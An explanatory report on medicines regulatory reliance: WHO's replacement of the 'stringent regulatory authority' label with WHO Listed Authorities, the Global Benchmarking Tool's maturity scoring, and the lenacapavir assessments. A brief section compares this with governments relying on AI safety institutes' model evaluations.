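# From stringent regulatory authorities to WHO Listed Authorities: testing which medicines regulators, and which AI safety institutes, can be relied on

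## Why do countries rely on other countries' reviewers, and how can they tell whom to trust?

In most countries, a company needs marketing authorization from the national medicines regulator before it can sell a medicine. The regulator grants this after reviewers have assessed the evidence that the product works, is safe and is well made. Most countries have too few specialists to do that from scratch for every product, so many regulators practise reliance, which means using another authority's assessment to reach their own decision while remaining responsible for that decision. For years they relied mainly on "stringent regulatory authorities", a label that came with membership of, or ties to, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree technical guidelines. The World Health Organization (WHO) is replacing that label with "WHO Listed Authority", which a regulator becomes only after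 an evaluation. Governments that want to know whether an advanced AI model is dangerous, but cannot test it themselves, also need someone else's assessment.

### From dossier to authorization

The process starts when the company submits a dossier containing its laboratory and animal studies, its clinical trials, a description of how it makes the product, the proposed label and a plan for managing known risks. Under the Egyptian Drug Authority's *Good Review Practice Guideline* (2021), which adapts WHO's guidance, staff first validate the application by checking that it is complete. In the scientific review that follows, specialists from several fields judge whether the evidence meets the standards for safety, efficacy and quality. They can keep questioning the company until they know enough to reach a conclusion.

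WHO's published timeline of its own assessment of lenacapavir tablets shows how assessors and a company can go back and forth. Lenacapavir is a drug against HIV infection from the American company Gilead Sciences, and it also comes as a long-acting injection. In August 2025 the assessment team reviewed the data on the tablets and asked for more. Gilead answered in September, the team met and asked again, and Gilead answered again the same month. The team then found that the quality data met WHO's requirements, and WHO listed the tablets on 6 October.

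The reviewers produce an assessment report, which sets out the company's evidence, their analysis of it and a recommendation. This is the document another country would want to use. In Zimbabwe, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*, colleagues inside the agency check the report before it goes to a registration committee.

*Assessment of compliance with good review practices by medicine assessors* (Chisha, Leigh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces WHO's ten principles for a good review. Among other things, reviewers should be unbiased, base their findings on current science, follow every issue through, manage the review as a project with steps and targets, and write a report clear enough for others to use. They should also consider the conditions in which people will use and store the product, and read the parts of the dossier together, so that a finding about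 manufacturing, for example, informs how they interpret the clinical data.

The remaining principles are harder to verify from outside. A good review identifies potential concerns, investigates them and proposes solutions. It also tests whether the company's data are sound, relevant and complete. The Egyptian guideline likewise expects reviewers to appraise what the company presents instead of accepting it. An outsider can tell from a report whether it is clear and well organised, but not whether the reviewers missed a warning sign.

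### Why many regulators cannot do this for every product

Zambia's regulator receives about 40 applications for human medicines a month, most of them for generics, and Chisha and colleagues counted 16 reviewers in the department that handles them. Each reviewer therefore has about 30 new applications a year, and the work spans chemistry, toxicology, clinical statistics and factory practice.

Larger agencies are strained too. Egypt has about 220 assessors for marketing authorization and more than 12,000 registered products on its market. *An evaluation of perceptions and implementation of good review practices* (Zaki, Salek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 55 of those assessors, who listed heavy workload, thin staffing and time pressure among the main barriers. Yet Egypt is one of the stronger cases, as one of only ten African countries that have reached the third of WHO's four grades for regulatory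 systems. Mozambique joined that group in August 2026, as reported in allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Worldwide, two in three national regulators were below that grade in 2025, according to a WHO policy document (2021, since revised to include newer figures).

Reviewing dossiers is only part of a regulator's job. It also has to watch for side effects among local patients, take bad products off the market and oversee local factories, and no foreign agency will do that for it. The core of WHO's case for reliance, in its 2021 guidance on good reliance practices, is that a regulator should use what others have already done well and assign its own staff to the work that only it can do.

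Reliance can save a lot of time. According to allAfrica's *Breakthrough HIV Prevention Jab Given Green Light in SA*, South Africa registered lenacapavir about eight months after Gilead applied, whereas registration typically takes well over a year. The South African regulator, SAHPRA, had reviewed the drug with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), under a procedure in which EMA and participating regulators assess high-priority medicines together (SAHPRA, 2025).

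### Reliance, and how it differs from recognition

In its policy document, WHO distinguishes two reasons for a regulator to rely on others. Reliance adds capacity when the regulator has the right experts but too few for the work, and it supplies knowledge when the regulator has no such experts.

A regulator that is only short of time can test a foreign regulator's work by redoing part of the analysis in one report and seeing whether its own staff agree. A regulator with nobody who understands, for example, gene therapy cannot run that check, so it has the greatest need to choose well whom it trusts.

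Reliance also comes in degrees. For marketing authorization, WHO's guidance on reliance describes four pathways, each with more work for the relying authority than the last:

- It verifies that the product is the same one that the other authority assessed, down to the composition, the manufacturing process and the suppliers of the active ingredient. Every other pathway includes this check.
- It confirms that the foreign conclusion holds locally. A hotter climate may spoil the product sooner, and patients may have other diseases or take other medicines alongside it.
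- It carries out an abridged assessment of the data on quality, safety and efficacy, with the foreign report as a guide.
- It assesses the product jointly with other authorities, which may divide the dossier among themselves.

EMA's review of lenacapavir somewhat resembled the joint pathway, and Kristyanto, González-Tomé and colleagues (2026), in *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir*, present it as a case of international collaboration. Experts from WHO and eight national regulators, including those of Kenya, Thailand and Zambia, joined the scientific discussions and shared their knowledge of their own health systems. In *New injection for easier prevention of HIV infection*, EMA tells national regulators that they can rely on its committee's assessment when deciding whether to use the medicine.

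A regulator that relies on EMA can read a favourable report and still refuse the product, or approve it for fewer patients. The US National Academies' *Glossary* defines recognition, by contrast, as one regulator's routine acceptance of another's work and decisions. WHO treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance, in which the regulator does no further assessment and usually needs binding legal provisions. Member states of the European Union have had a mutual recognition procedure for marketing authorizations since 1995. Mutual recognition agreements are slow to set up because each side must first examine the other's system and establish that the two are equivalent. A country that relies on others one-sidedly usually has no such examination to draw on.

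### Who uses a list of trusted regulators

An international list of trusted authorities is most obviously useful to national regulators. WHO advises each of them to publish the authorities it relies on and its criteria for choosing them, and a ready-made list saves much of that work.

WHO also relies on other regulators' reviews. In its prequalification programme, it assesses medical products and tells United Nations agencies and other buyers which ones meet its standards. It prequalified lenacapavir through a new abridged pathway based on EMA's opinion. According to WHO's *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025), this took 36 days from acceptance of the application, including the time Gilead took to respond.

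Purchasers also rely on regulators' reviews, since they have to decide what to buy and may never read a dossier themselves. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, required products bought with its grants to have either WHO prequalification or approval from a stringent regulatory authority (Ravelo, 2022, *WHO's new scheme to globally recognize regulatory authorities*). The Asian Development Bank set a similar condition for COVID-19 vaccine loans. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, supplies more than two billion vaccine doses a year, and an opinion article in International Health Policies credits prequalification for that scale. A manufacturer's access to some very large buyers can therefore depend on which regulator it chooses. The Global Fund signed an agreement with Gilead to buy lenacapavir for low- and middle-income countries (Global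 Fund, 2025), and by April 2026 it and the United States were aiming to reach three million people with the drug through 2028 (Global Fund, 2026).

Trusting other reviewers too little leads to redundant reviews, which take up scarce experts' time and can delay products that people need. The same opinion article questions what prequalification added for lenacapavir, given that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EMA had already assessed the drug. Trusting the wrong reviewer is worse in one respect, because every country that relies on a mistaken assessment repeats the mistake. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment where possible, but accepts that a regulator will sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on another reviewer's assessment. Several approvals may then look like independent confirmation even though only one team studied the data.

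### Four kinds of evidence about a reviewer

WHO's *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products* starts from the premise that people who use medicines usually cannot judge their quality, so the public has to entrust that judgement to a regulator. A regulator that relies on a foreign review is often in much the same position as the patient, and may not even get to read the review. WHO counts lack of access to complete assessments among the major barriers to reliance. Zimbabwe's regulator, for example, does not publish its reports, even in redacted form. WHO (2018) set out a scheme for sharing trusted regulators' reports with agencies that have fewer resources, but manufacturers decide whether the sharing can happen.

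A complete report would help, but to find out whether the reviewers overlooked something, the relying regulator would need the dossier, the specialists and the months of work that it was trying to do without. So it needs evidence about the reviewer, and there are broadly four kinds.

**Membership** is the easiest evidence to check, since anyone can look it up in a minute. If a regulator belongs to a respected international body, other countries can infer that its peers accept it and that it has agreed to common technical standards. But membership is evidence of competence only if the body assessed the regulator's competence before admitting it, or would expel it for poor work. The old "stringent" label was based on this kind of evidence.

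**Documented systems** are the laws, written procedures, report templates, training records and quality audits that a competent agency ought to have. An outside assessor can check them against a fixed list of requirements, as WHO does in its benchmarking. This takes more effort than reading a membership list, but it can expose gaps, such as a regulator with no legal power to recall a product. It cannot establish whether reviewers follow the documents in practice. Of the 12 Zambian reviewers who answered the survey by Chisha and colleagues, eight reported that their agency had formally adopted good review practices, with procedures, training and monitoring, but only five reported that these practices were fully part of their department's daily work. In Egypt, Zaki and colleagues found that answers differed by rank. Six of the seven directors and department heads in the sample reported full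 adoption in their departments, compared with three of the 17 junior assessors. These are small surveys of opinion, and junior staff may know less about the agency's policies. Still, an inspector who talks mainly to management could overestimate how fully the practices have been adopted.

**Samples of work** give more direct evidence of how good the reviews are. Experienced assessors check a set of completed reviews to see whether the reviewers noticed the weak points in the data, asked the company the right questions and reached a conclusion that the evidence supports. WHO has added a check on regulators' output to its evaluation for the new list. Such checks take experts' time and require access to confidential files, and the results depend a good deal on who picks the sample. The assessors can also miss the same problem that the reviewers missed.

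**The record of past decisions** is the evidence a relying country would most like to have. It shows how often the regulator approved a product that later proved harmful, or caught a fault that others had let through, but it builds up slowly and is hard to interpret. If most applications are for sound products, a careless reviewer who approves nearly everything will look good for years. Wrong refusals are even harder to spot, because nobody in that country sees how the product would have performed. An agency that reviews difficult new drugs may also have more failures than one that handles only familiar generics, even if it is no worse at reviewing.

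### The same problem with AI models

An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain's opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its testers examine questions such as whether a model can help someone with little training make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer systems, and how hard it is to bypass the refusals its developer has built in. A state that relied on an institute would learn which version of a model the testers examined, what they tried and what they found. Some details would probably be missing, because developers have trade secrets and attackers could use a published method for defeating a safeguard. The state might use the findings to decide whether its own agencies should adopt the model, or what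 to demand of the developer.

Such a state could seldom check the findings. It may have no access to the model before release, and no specialists in, say, virology who also know how to elicit an AI system's full capabilities. A reassuring result would be the hardest to interpret. If an institute reports that it found no dangerous capability, the model may lack it, or the testers may not have been skilled enough to bring it out, and the report could read the same in either case. The relying state would therefore have to judge the testers, using the same four kinds of evidence.

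## What was a stringent regulatory authority, and why did WHO drop the label?

The label "stringent regulatory authority" (SRA) was first used to guide medicine purchasing. WHO and the Global Fund needed to know which medicines they could accept because another regulator had approved them. WHO traces the concept to 2003, and the Global Fund first published a definition in 2008. In WHO's later wording, a regulator qualified through its place in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. The definition included no criteria for a regulator's reviewers, budget or past decisions.

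### Three ways to qualify

A regulator could be a member of the ICH, an observer there, or a member's partner in a legally binding mutual recognition agreement. WHO's *Clarification with Respect to a Stringent Regulatory Organization* (2016) names the authorities that had qualified by each route:

- The members were the FDA, the European Commission and Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, which acts together with Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency.
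- The observers were Health Canada and the European Free Trade Association, for which the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, took part.
- The treaty partners were Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The European Commission's entry covered a network of agencies. WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), which governs the sharing of SRAs' reports with other regulators, accepts products that went through EMA's central procedure. It also accepts products that national regulators authorised under the European Union's shared procedures, if those regulators agree to take part. The SRA label also covered single countries as different in size as Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, and the United States.

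The label mattered a great deal to manufacturers because large buyers relied on it. According to Macé, Rägo and Ravinetto's *How the concept of WHO-listed authorities will change international procurement policies*, these buyers bought SRA-approved products without reassessment if the supplier could prove that the product was essentially the one the SRA had approved, made at the same site to the same specifications. A product with neither SRA approval nor WHO prequalification needed a further assessment first. Some national purchasing bodies also favoured SRA-approved products in their tenders. WHO's prequalification programme accepted SRA reviews from the start, and most of the first products on its list came by that route, according to WHO's *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025).

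### How the ICH's reform broke the definition

Before the reform, any regulator that the ICH admitted would automatically become an SRA, and WHO had no say. WHO (2014) referred readers to the ICH's website for the list of members and noted that the observers and treaty partners could change "from time to time". WHO's lack of control made little difference while the only member regulators were those of the United States, the European Union and Japan.

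In 2015 the ICH changed its name from "Conference" to "Council" and began to admit regulators from other parts of the world. If WHO had left its definition of a stringent regulatory authority unchanged, each admission would have added a country whose approvals the Global Fund and United Nations agencies accepted without further checks. But the ICH did not assess how well its new members reviewed medicines. Ward (2019), in *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool*, a presentation on behalf of WHO, points out that the ICH exists to harmonise requirements and has neither the remit nor the competence to assess regulators.

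WHO responded by freezing the list. Its interim definition counted a regulator as an SRA only if it had been a member, observer or treaty partner before 23 October 2015. WHO's policy document dates the change to 2017, when its expert committee on medicines quality adopted the definition, but the prequalification programme was already applying the same cut-off in September 2016.

The freeze kept untested regulators out, but it also changed the meaning of "stringent" from a regulator that took part in the ICH to one that had done so by a particular date. A regulator could not gain or lose the label through anything it did after that date.

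### South Korea on the wrong side of the date

South Korea's medicines regulator joined the ICH in 2016. Under the 2014 wording, it would have become an SRA on joining, but the cut-off excluded it, even though it now belonged to the same body as the FDA.

A Korean company that wanted to sell a medicine to a programme with a Global Fund grant needed more than approval at home. It had to seek WHO prequalification or apply to an SRA, so a second team would review a product that Korean reviewers had already assessed. A Swiss competitor with Swissmedic's approval could skip that step. Jinho Shin, a WHO medical officer, says in Asia Business Daily's *The Significance of KFDA’s Selection as a WHO Listed Authority* that United Nations agencies waived some of their quality certification requirements for bidders from SRA countries.

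The SRA label doesn't show whether Korea's regulator was good enough in 2016. The regulator later reached the highest grade in WHO's benchmarking for both medicines and vaccines, and WHO listed it under the new scheme in October 2023. The listing followed more than two years of preparation, so it is weak evidence about the agency's standard seven years earlier. But if the agency was already excellent in 2016, or became so in 2018, the SRA definition could not have taken that into account.

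Singapore is a similar case. It had never been an SRA, but Ravelo reported that in April 2022 it was the only country with WHO's top grade. Benchmarking is voluntary, and the SRAs had not yet received formal grades, presumably because they had little to gain from applying. Singapore's grade therefore does not show that its reviewers were better than those in the United States or Japan.

### Testing the criticisms

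*WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (Broojerdi, Salvati and colleagues, 2024) lists the objections that had built up against the label. All six authors work in the WHO department that runs the label's replacement, so they have a stake in the comparison, but readers can check most of the objections against the label's definition.

One objection to the label was that it admitted no new members. This was true after the cut-off, as Korea found. Before then, a regulator could join only if the ICH admitted it or an existing member signed a treaty with it. Neither route required a test of the regulator's reviews. According to Ravelo, WHO's member states had been asking for a way to join and a transparent process for reaching the standard.

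One objection to the label was that the SRAs were concentrated in rich countries. None was in Africa or Latin America. A fair test would probably also have produced a list dominated by rich countries, because reviewing medicines takes money and specialists. In May 2018, by a WHO count that Ward presents, 144 of 194 member states had regulatory systems in the lower two of WHO's four grades. But the label gave a regulator outside the rich countries no way to show that it was an exception.

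Macé and colleagues worry that the label gave the mistaken impression that a regulator had to be in the industrialised north to count as stringent, however well it performed. After the freeze, that impression was more accurate than they acknowledge. Calling some regulators "stringent" also suggests that the others are lax. An official at one SRA told Broojerdi and colleagues that countries may feel much more confident relying on a regulator in their own region, but the old list included none from Africa or Latin America.

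Macé and colleagues also criticise the "blanket" classification. The label covered all of a regulator's functions and products, but a regulator that reviews generic tablets well may have little experience with vaccines or may be weak at inspecting factories. A regulator outside the ICH could get no credit for being excellent at one task. In practice, large buyers used the label mainly to decide whether to accept a marketing authorization, so its coverage of other functions did less harm. But the buyer of an unusual product still could not tell from the label whether the regulator had ever reviewed anything like it.

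WHO's treatment of vaccines shows that a more specific test was feasible. WHO began benchmarking vaccine regulators in 1997, and a vaccine maker could apply for prequalification only if WHO considered its national regulator "functional". WHO extended benchmarking to medicines regulators in 2001, before the earliest known use of the SRA concept, but the SRA definition did not use the results.

The most serious criticism of the label is that it did not require anyone to evaluate the regulators. In its 2018 procedure for sharing reports, WHO said it recognised SRAs' evaluations because SRAs applied standards similar to its own. But a regulator can adopt a good standard and apply it badly. Regulators that qualified through a mutual recognition agreement were a partial exception, since the two sides to such an agreement normally examine each other's systems first. Australia may therefore have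 faced more outside scrutiny before getting the label than the ICH's founding members did. Even so, the definition did not specify what an agreement had to cover, and one limited to factory inspections would have satisfied its wording.

A country relying on an SRA had no published findings about that agency to consult. After the freeze, an agency could have lost half its reviewers and kept its SRA status, so a country could not have learned of a decline from the label. None of this shows that any SRA was a poor reviewer.

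Most of these faults stem from the ICH's lack of a mandate to assess regulators. Buyers treated ICH membership as proof of competence, which worked tolerably well because the early members happened to be large, well-funded agencies. The ICH had good reason to admit other regulators, since it wanted its guidelines widely adopted, but membership became a less reliable sign of competence once it did.

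### What the label had going for it

Even so, buyers used the label for well over a decade, and they had sensible reasons. It took almost no resources to run, since nobody had to assemble an assessment team, read confidential files or argue over a grade. By contrast, regulators going through the new evaluation told Broojerdi and colleagues that they had set up task forces of dedicated staff, some from outside the agency. One said the main challenge was finding the right expert for each question and the documents to support the answer. This work occupied experts who could otherwise have been reviewing medicines.

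A short, fixed list is also easy to write into a contract. A procurement officer with no scientific training can check whether Health Canada approved a product. The Asian Development Bank could write SRA approval into the terms of its COVID-19 vaccine loans without setting up its own system for judging regulators. A list that grades regulators separately by function and product, and from which they can be removed, is more informative, but buyers have to look up more details and keep checking for changes.

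The best argument for the label is the quality of the agencies that held it. Macé and colleagues favour replacing it, but they call buyers' reliance on SRAs and prequalification "fully justified" given the harm that bad medicines do, and they cite a WHO estimate that about 10% of medicines in low- and middle-income countries are of poor quality. They write that the SRA concept was based on adequate staff, money and facilities and on robust, transparent procedures.

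A buyer in that position may reasonably prefer a list that is too short. If the list wrongly omits Korea, a Korean manufacturer loses sales and the buyer may pay more or wait longer, but if it includes a careless regulator, patients may take a medicine that does not work. Restricting the list to regulators that had qualified before the cut-off date was a crude way to keep careless ones out, but as a stopgap it was easier to defend than admitting every new ICH member.

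This is a good argument for trusting those particular agencies, but a poor one for using ICH membership to choose them. The FDA's record would have been just as long if the ICH had never existed, and buyers could have named the FDA directly in their rules. Macé and colleagues also do not compare how products approved by SRAs and by other regulators turned out, so their case rests on the agencies' resources and reputation. Pink Sheet's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that EFPIA, the association of Europe's research-based drug companies, agreed that a review of the SRA concept made sense.

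### Writing the replacement, 2014 to 2022

Unlike the ICH, WHO already had a mandate to evaluate regulatory systems. In 2014 the World Health Assembly, where member states set WHO's policy, passed Resolution 67.20, which called on WHO to apply evaluation tools to these systems and to gather and analyse evidence of how they performed. Two years later WHO introduced its Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT), which places a country's regulatory system at one of four maturity levels.

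More than 360 delegates from national regulatory authorities met in Cape Town from 29 November to 2 December 2016. In recommendations set out in WHO's *17th International Conference of Drug Regulatory Authorities* (2016), they urged WHO to consider moving away from the term "stringent" and to be more open about benchmarking results, so that countries could use them when deciding which regulators to rely on.

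WHO published a first proposal for comment in August 2017. Under it, existing SRAs would stay on the list without examination (grandfathering), while newcomers would need maturity level 4, the highest. A regulator could also seek listing for a single function or group of products, which addressed the complaint about the blanket label.

That October the expert committee recommended replacing "stringent regulatory authority" with "WHO-listed authority" (WLA). Its report for WHO kept the exemption for existing SRAs. Newcomers would need to complete a benchmarking assessment and an "agreed and transparent confidence-building process", which the committee left for WHO to design. If WHO had fully followed this plan, the new list would have started with the same regulators as the old one, still unexamined.

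Over the next two years WHO considered opening the list to regulators at maturity level 3 (ML 3), meaning a stable and well-functioning system. The Pan American Health Organization's notice *New revision of WHO Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT)* described future WLAs as regulators "objectively documented to perform at ML 3 or ML 4". Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made “More Transparent” In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities* repeated the description. Read literally, the description meant a benchmarking grade alone would be enough for a listing.

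In January 2019, Ward's plan still included a confidence-building step. He suggested that WHO might sample assessment reports, observe audits, exchange staff, take part in dossier reviews or run proficiency tests of laboratories. He also planned for two classes of WLA, and equated only those at level 4 with the old SRAs. According to *WHO Outlines Process to Designate Regulators as WHO-Listed Authorities* (Brennan, 2019), WHO's May 2019 concept note kept the two classes and combined benchmarking with an evaluation of performance.

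WHO had good reason not to base the listing on the benchmarking grade alone. In a 2015 consultation, member states raised doubts about how well benchmarking measured a regulator's output. WHO (2020) explained in slides for a later meeting that benchmarking shows how well a regulator is set up, but assessors do not have time to establish whether it performs consistently. A listing based only on the grade would have been far better founded than one based on ICH membership, but it would not have shown whether the regulator's reviews were good.

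The plan changed most at consultative meetings in Geneva in September 2019, which drew 27 member states and 25 representatives of other organisations. The participants agreed to drop the two classes, so that a listing would show what a regulator could be relied on for without mentioning its maturity level. They also agreed that no existing authority would enter automatically, so the FDA and EMA would have to be evaluated too, though WHO could take account of their records. In April that year, GaBI Online's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool Revision VI includes ‘Listed Authorities’* (2019) had reported that every SRA would count as WHO-listed. The participants also wanted more time for pilots and put off the first list until 2021 at the earliest.

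In the draft policy of December 2019, level 3 was a condition of entry. RAPS's *WHO Drafts Policy on Designating Regulators as Listed Authorities* (2020), from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that a regulator below that level could not be considered, and that one above it still had to pass the evaluation. Thirty organisations, 18 of them regulatory authorities, sent WHO 241 comments on the draft, and the slides from 2020 list several requests that WHO turned down:

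- Some respondents wanted to admit only regulators at level 4. WHO kept the entry point at level 3, on the ground that every applicant would have to meet the same performance criteria.
- Others asked again for automatic entry for SRAs, which WHO refused because the Geneva meetings had settled the matter.
- One proposal would have let a regional group of regulators apply as a single authority only if its members shared a common legal framework. WHO objected that only the European Union could meet that condition, which would have shut out the regional systems then developing in Africa.

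WHO added a rule that a regulator cannot be listed for a function or type of product for which it relies entirely on others. At a meeting in June 2020, some member states saw a contradiction between this rule and WHO's strong encouragement of reliance. The rule is easier to justify from the point of view of a country that uses the list. Such a country wants a regulator that can do the review itself, and would gain little from one that passes on another agency's conclusion.

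The expert committee endorsed the policy in October 2020, and WHO published it in July 2021. The policy narrowed the level 4 requirement. A regulator needs level 3 overall, but it must meet the GBT's level 4 requirements for each function and product category in its listing, and then pass the performance evaluation. The policy also limits a first listing to five years and allows WHO to remove a regulator and publish its reasons, neither of which the SRA label provided for.

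WHO launched the scheme on 31 March 2022, two years after the concept note's date for the first pilots. The operational guidance and the manual for performance evaluation date from the same month (WHO 2022). The new list was empty at launch. To avoid disrupting the supply of medicines, WHO put the regulators of 56 countries on a transitional list, which combined the SRAs with authorities that had earned standing under its other schemes. They had until 31 March 2027 to complete the evaluation, although a WHO director told Ravelo that for some SRAs it might amount to a "light audit".

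The old label has been slow to disappear. In March 2025 WHO issued a procedure for products it had prequalified on the basis of SRA approval. That June, WHO was still moving SRAs to WLA status through shortened evaluations, according to its *PQT pathways for products approved by WLAs ML3 ML4 NRAs* (2025).

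## What does the Global Benchmarking Tool measure?

WHO adds a regulator to its new list only after the country has reached level 3 on the Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT), so what a listing means depends partly on what that level means. The GBT mainly measures whether a country has the laws, organisation, procedures and resources to regulate medical products, and whether its institutions use them. It gives much less information about how well reviewers judge a particular medicine.

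### One system, eight functions

In its benchmarking manual, WHO (2023) applies the grade to a country's whole regulatory system, which often spans several institutions. For example, the agency that authorises medicines may rely on a separate laboratory to test them and on the national immunization programme to report harm from vaccines. Even if each institution did its own job properly, an urgent warning might not get from one to another, and assessors who visited only the main agency might miss this.

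The GBT has one part on the system as a whole and eight on particular functions. Each part contains indicators, and each indicator groups several sub-indicators, which are the single requirements that assessors score. Every sub-indicator belongs to one of the four maturity levels. In slides from 2022, WHO gives the numbers:

| Part of the GBT | What it covers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
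|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulatory system | Legal basis, governance, independence, funding, crisis plans | 4 | 7 | 27 | 22 | 60 |
| Marketing authorization | Assessing products before sale | 6 | 2 | 23 | 4 | 35 |
| Vigilance | Detecting and assessing side effects | 5 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 26 |
| Market surveillance and control | Imports, advertising, substandard and fake products | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 27 |
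| Licensing establishments | Permits for manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies | 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 19 |
| Regulatory inspection | Checking that these businesses follow standards | 3 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 26 |
| Laboratory testing | Testing the quality of products | 2 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 28 |
| Clinical trials oversight | Protecting participants and ensuring sound trials | 2 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 30 |
| Lot release | Official release of individual batches, mainly of vaccines | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
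| **All parts** | | **28** | **32** | **152** | **56** | **268** |

Marketing authorization matters most to a country that wants to use foreign reviews, but it accounts for only 35 of the 268 sub-indicators. More than half of the sub-indicators belong to level 3, WHO's target for national systems.

The requirements follow a rough order, which Eswara Reddy (2023), an official at India's drug regulator, sets out in training slides. Laws and regulations come first, then guidelines, processes and resources, and finally continuous improvement and computerised procedures. WHO also groups the indicators into nine categories, such as legal provisions and resources, so that assessors can follow one theme across all the functions.

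This version of the tool, Revision VI, dates from November 2018, and WHO describes it as the latest release for medicines and vaccines. Extended versions cover blood products and medical devices. WHO used the device version to benchmark Singapore's regulator in February 2026 (WHO, 2026).

### Inside a fact sheet

Each sub-indicator has a fact sheet that gives the purpose of the requirement, the products it applies to, the evidence assessors should request and the scoring scale. The tool is 350 pages long, according to WHO.

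The manual reproduces one fact sheet in full. It covers a level 2 requirement that the regulator be independent of researchers, manufacturers, distributors and the offices that buy medicines. For example, a manufacturer's laboratory must not test products on the regulator's behalf, and people with an interest in selling a product should not sit on the body that decides on it. According to the fact sheet, some regulators used to make vaccines themselves, so they had to judge their own products.

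To check independence, assessors ask for organisation charts of the regulator and the wider system, and documents that define what each organisation does. These could reveal a structural conflict, such as a regulator that reports to the head of a state vaccine factory, but are much less likely to reveal that a minister phoned a reviewer about an application. The fact sheet's objective is that the regulator operates independently "consistently over time", which organisation charts alone cannot establish.

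Assessors give each sub-indicator one of four scores:

- **Not implemented (0):** there is no evidence that the country has done anything to meet the requirement.
- **Ongoing implementation (0.25):** the country has taken some steps, or has put some components in place but not others.
- **Partially implemented (0.75):** the country fully meets the requirement, but has done so too recently to show consistency.
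- **Fully implemented (1):** the country has met the requirement consistently, over a period of time or through repeated use.

"Partially implemented" is a confusing name for a score that means something is complete but new. The independence fact sheet also uses this score for a regulator that has taken some steps but is not yet independent, which is hard to tell apart from "ongoing implementation". The overlap has little effect on the final grade because the rule for maturity levels treats the two scores alike.

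Assessors can also mark some sub-indicators "not applicable", which removes them from the count. The country has to justify this, and the fact sheet must allow it. The fact sheet never allows it for independence.

### Four levels from a management standard

WHO adapted its maturity levels from ISO 9004, an international standard that offers organisations guidance on achieving sustained success. Europe's medicines agencies had already used maturity levels to benchmark themselves since 2004. The manual pairs each of WHO's levels with a description from the standard:

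- **Level 1:** some elements of a regulatory system exist. The ISO equivalent is "no formal approach".
- **Level 2:** the system is evolving and performs essential functions only in part. ISO calls this a "reactive approach".
- **Level 3:** the system is stable, well functioning and integrated, which corresponds to a "stable formal system approach".
- **Level 4:** the system operates at an advanced level of performance and keeps improving, or in ISO's words, "continual improvement emphasized".

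ISO 9004 is about managing an organisation, and the levels still reflect this. A regulator moves up by replacing improvised work with formal procedures, and then by monitoring and improving those procedures. Good procedures probably make reviewers less likely to skip part of a dossier. But an agency with an orderly process could still employ reviewers who fail to notice a badly designed trial.

### How scores become a level

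WHO does not set the level by adding up the points. Assessors enter their scores into a computerised version of the GBT, which applies the following rule to each function:

| Level | Must be fully implemented | May be ongoing or partially implemented | May be not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | Any number | Any number |
| 2 | 95% of level 1 and 2 sub-indicators combined | The other 5% | None |
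| 3 | All at levels 1 and 2, and 90% at level 3 | The other 10% at level 3 | None |
| 4 | All at levels 1 to 3, and 80% at level 4 | The other 20% at level 4 | None |

Some functions have so few sub-indicators that 5% or 10% of them is less than one. For these functions, WHO rounds the allowance up to one, provided that unfinished requirements across all functions stay within the same percentage. Every function gets at least level 1.

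Marketing authorization, for example, has 23 sub-indicators at level 3. Ten per cent of 23 is 2.3, which rounds to two. Suppose regulator A has fully implemented everything except two level 3 requirements, on which work is ongoing. It earns 33.5 of the 35 available points and reaches level 3. Regulator B has fully implemented 34 requirements but has not started on the last one, which is also at level 3. It earns more points than A, 34, but reaches only level 2, because the level 3 rule makes no allowance for requirements that a regulator has not started on.

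A country's overall level is the level of its lowest-rated function. In *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system at level 3 in every function except one, which is at level 2. That country is at level 2 overall. A country with some level 3 requirements unfinished can get level 3 overall only if it also has a plan to complete them within a year.

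A single requirement can therefore keep a country at a much lower level than its other scores would give it. Suppose a country has fully implemented 267 of the 268 sub-indicators but has no evidence that its regulator is independent. Independence is a level 2 requirement in the part on the system as a whole, so a score of zero puts that part, and so the country, at level 1. If the government then takes demonstrable steps towards independence, the score becomes "ongoing" and the country rises to level 2. When it can show full and consistent independence, it moves directly to level 4.

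This is harsh, but it makes sense for requirements as basic as independence, since excellent laboratories do not make up for a regulator that answers to the companies it regulates. It also lets relying countries infer that a system at level 3 overall has a marketing authorization function at level 3 or above, assuming that WHO assessed that function. A low overall level is less informative, because a country with a poor laboratory may still have good reviewers. WHO's official letters to countries at level 3 or 4 give the level of each function as well as the overall one.

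The grade also depends on what WHO agreed to assess. When Tanzania reached level 3 in 2018, assessors had used 251 sub-indicators, according to Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues. They left out the 17 on lot release because the assessment covered only medicines and imported vaccines. That was sensible, but it means two countries can hold the same level after being assessed on different sub-indicators.

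### What the GBT requires of reviewers

According to the manual, the GBT requires staff to have the competencies they need for their duties, but it generally neither defines those competencies nor tests them directly. During a benchmarking, assessors mostly infer competence from what the regulator produces. WHO describes the competencies in a separate Global Competency Framework, which a regulator can use to find gaps in its workforce and plan training.

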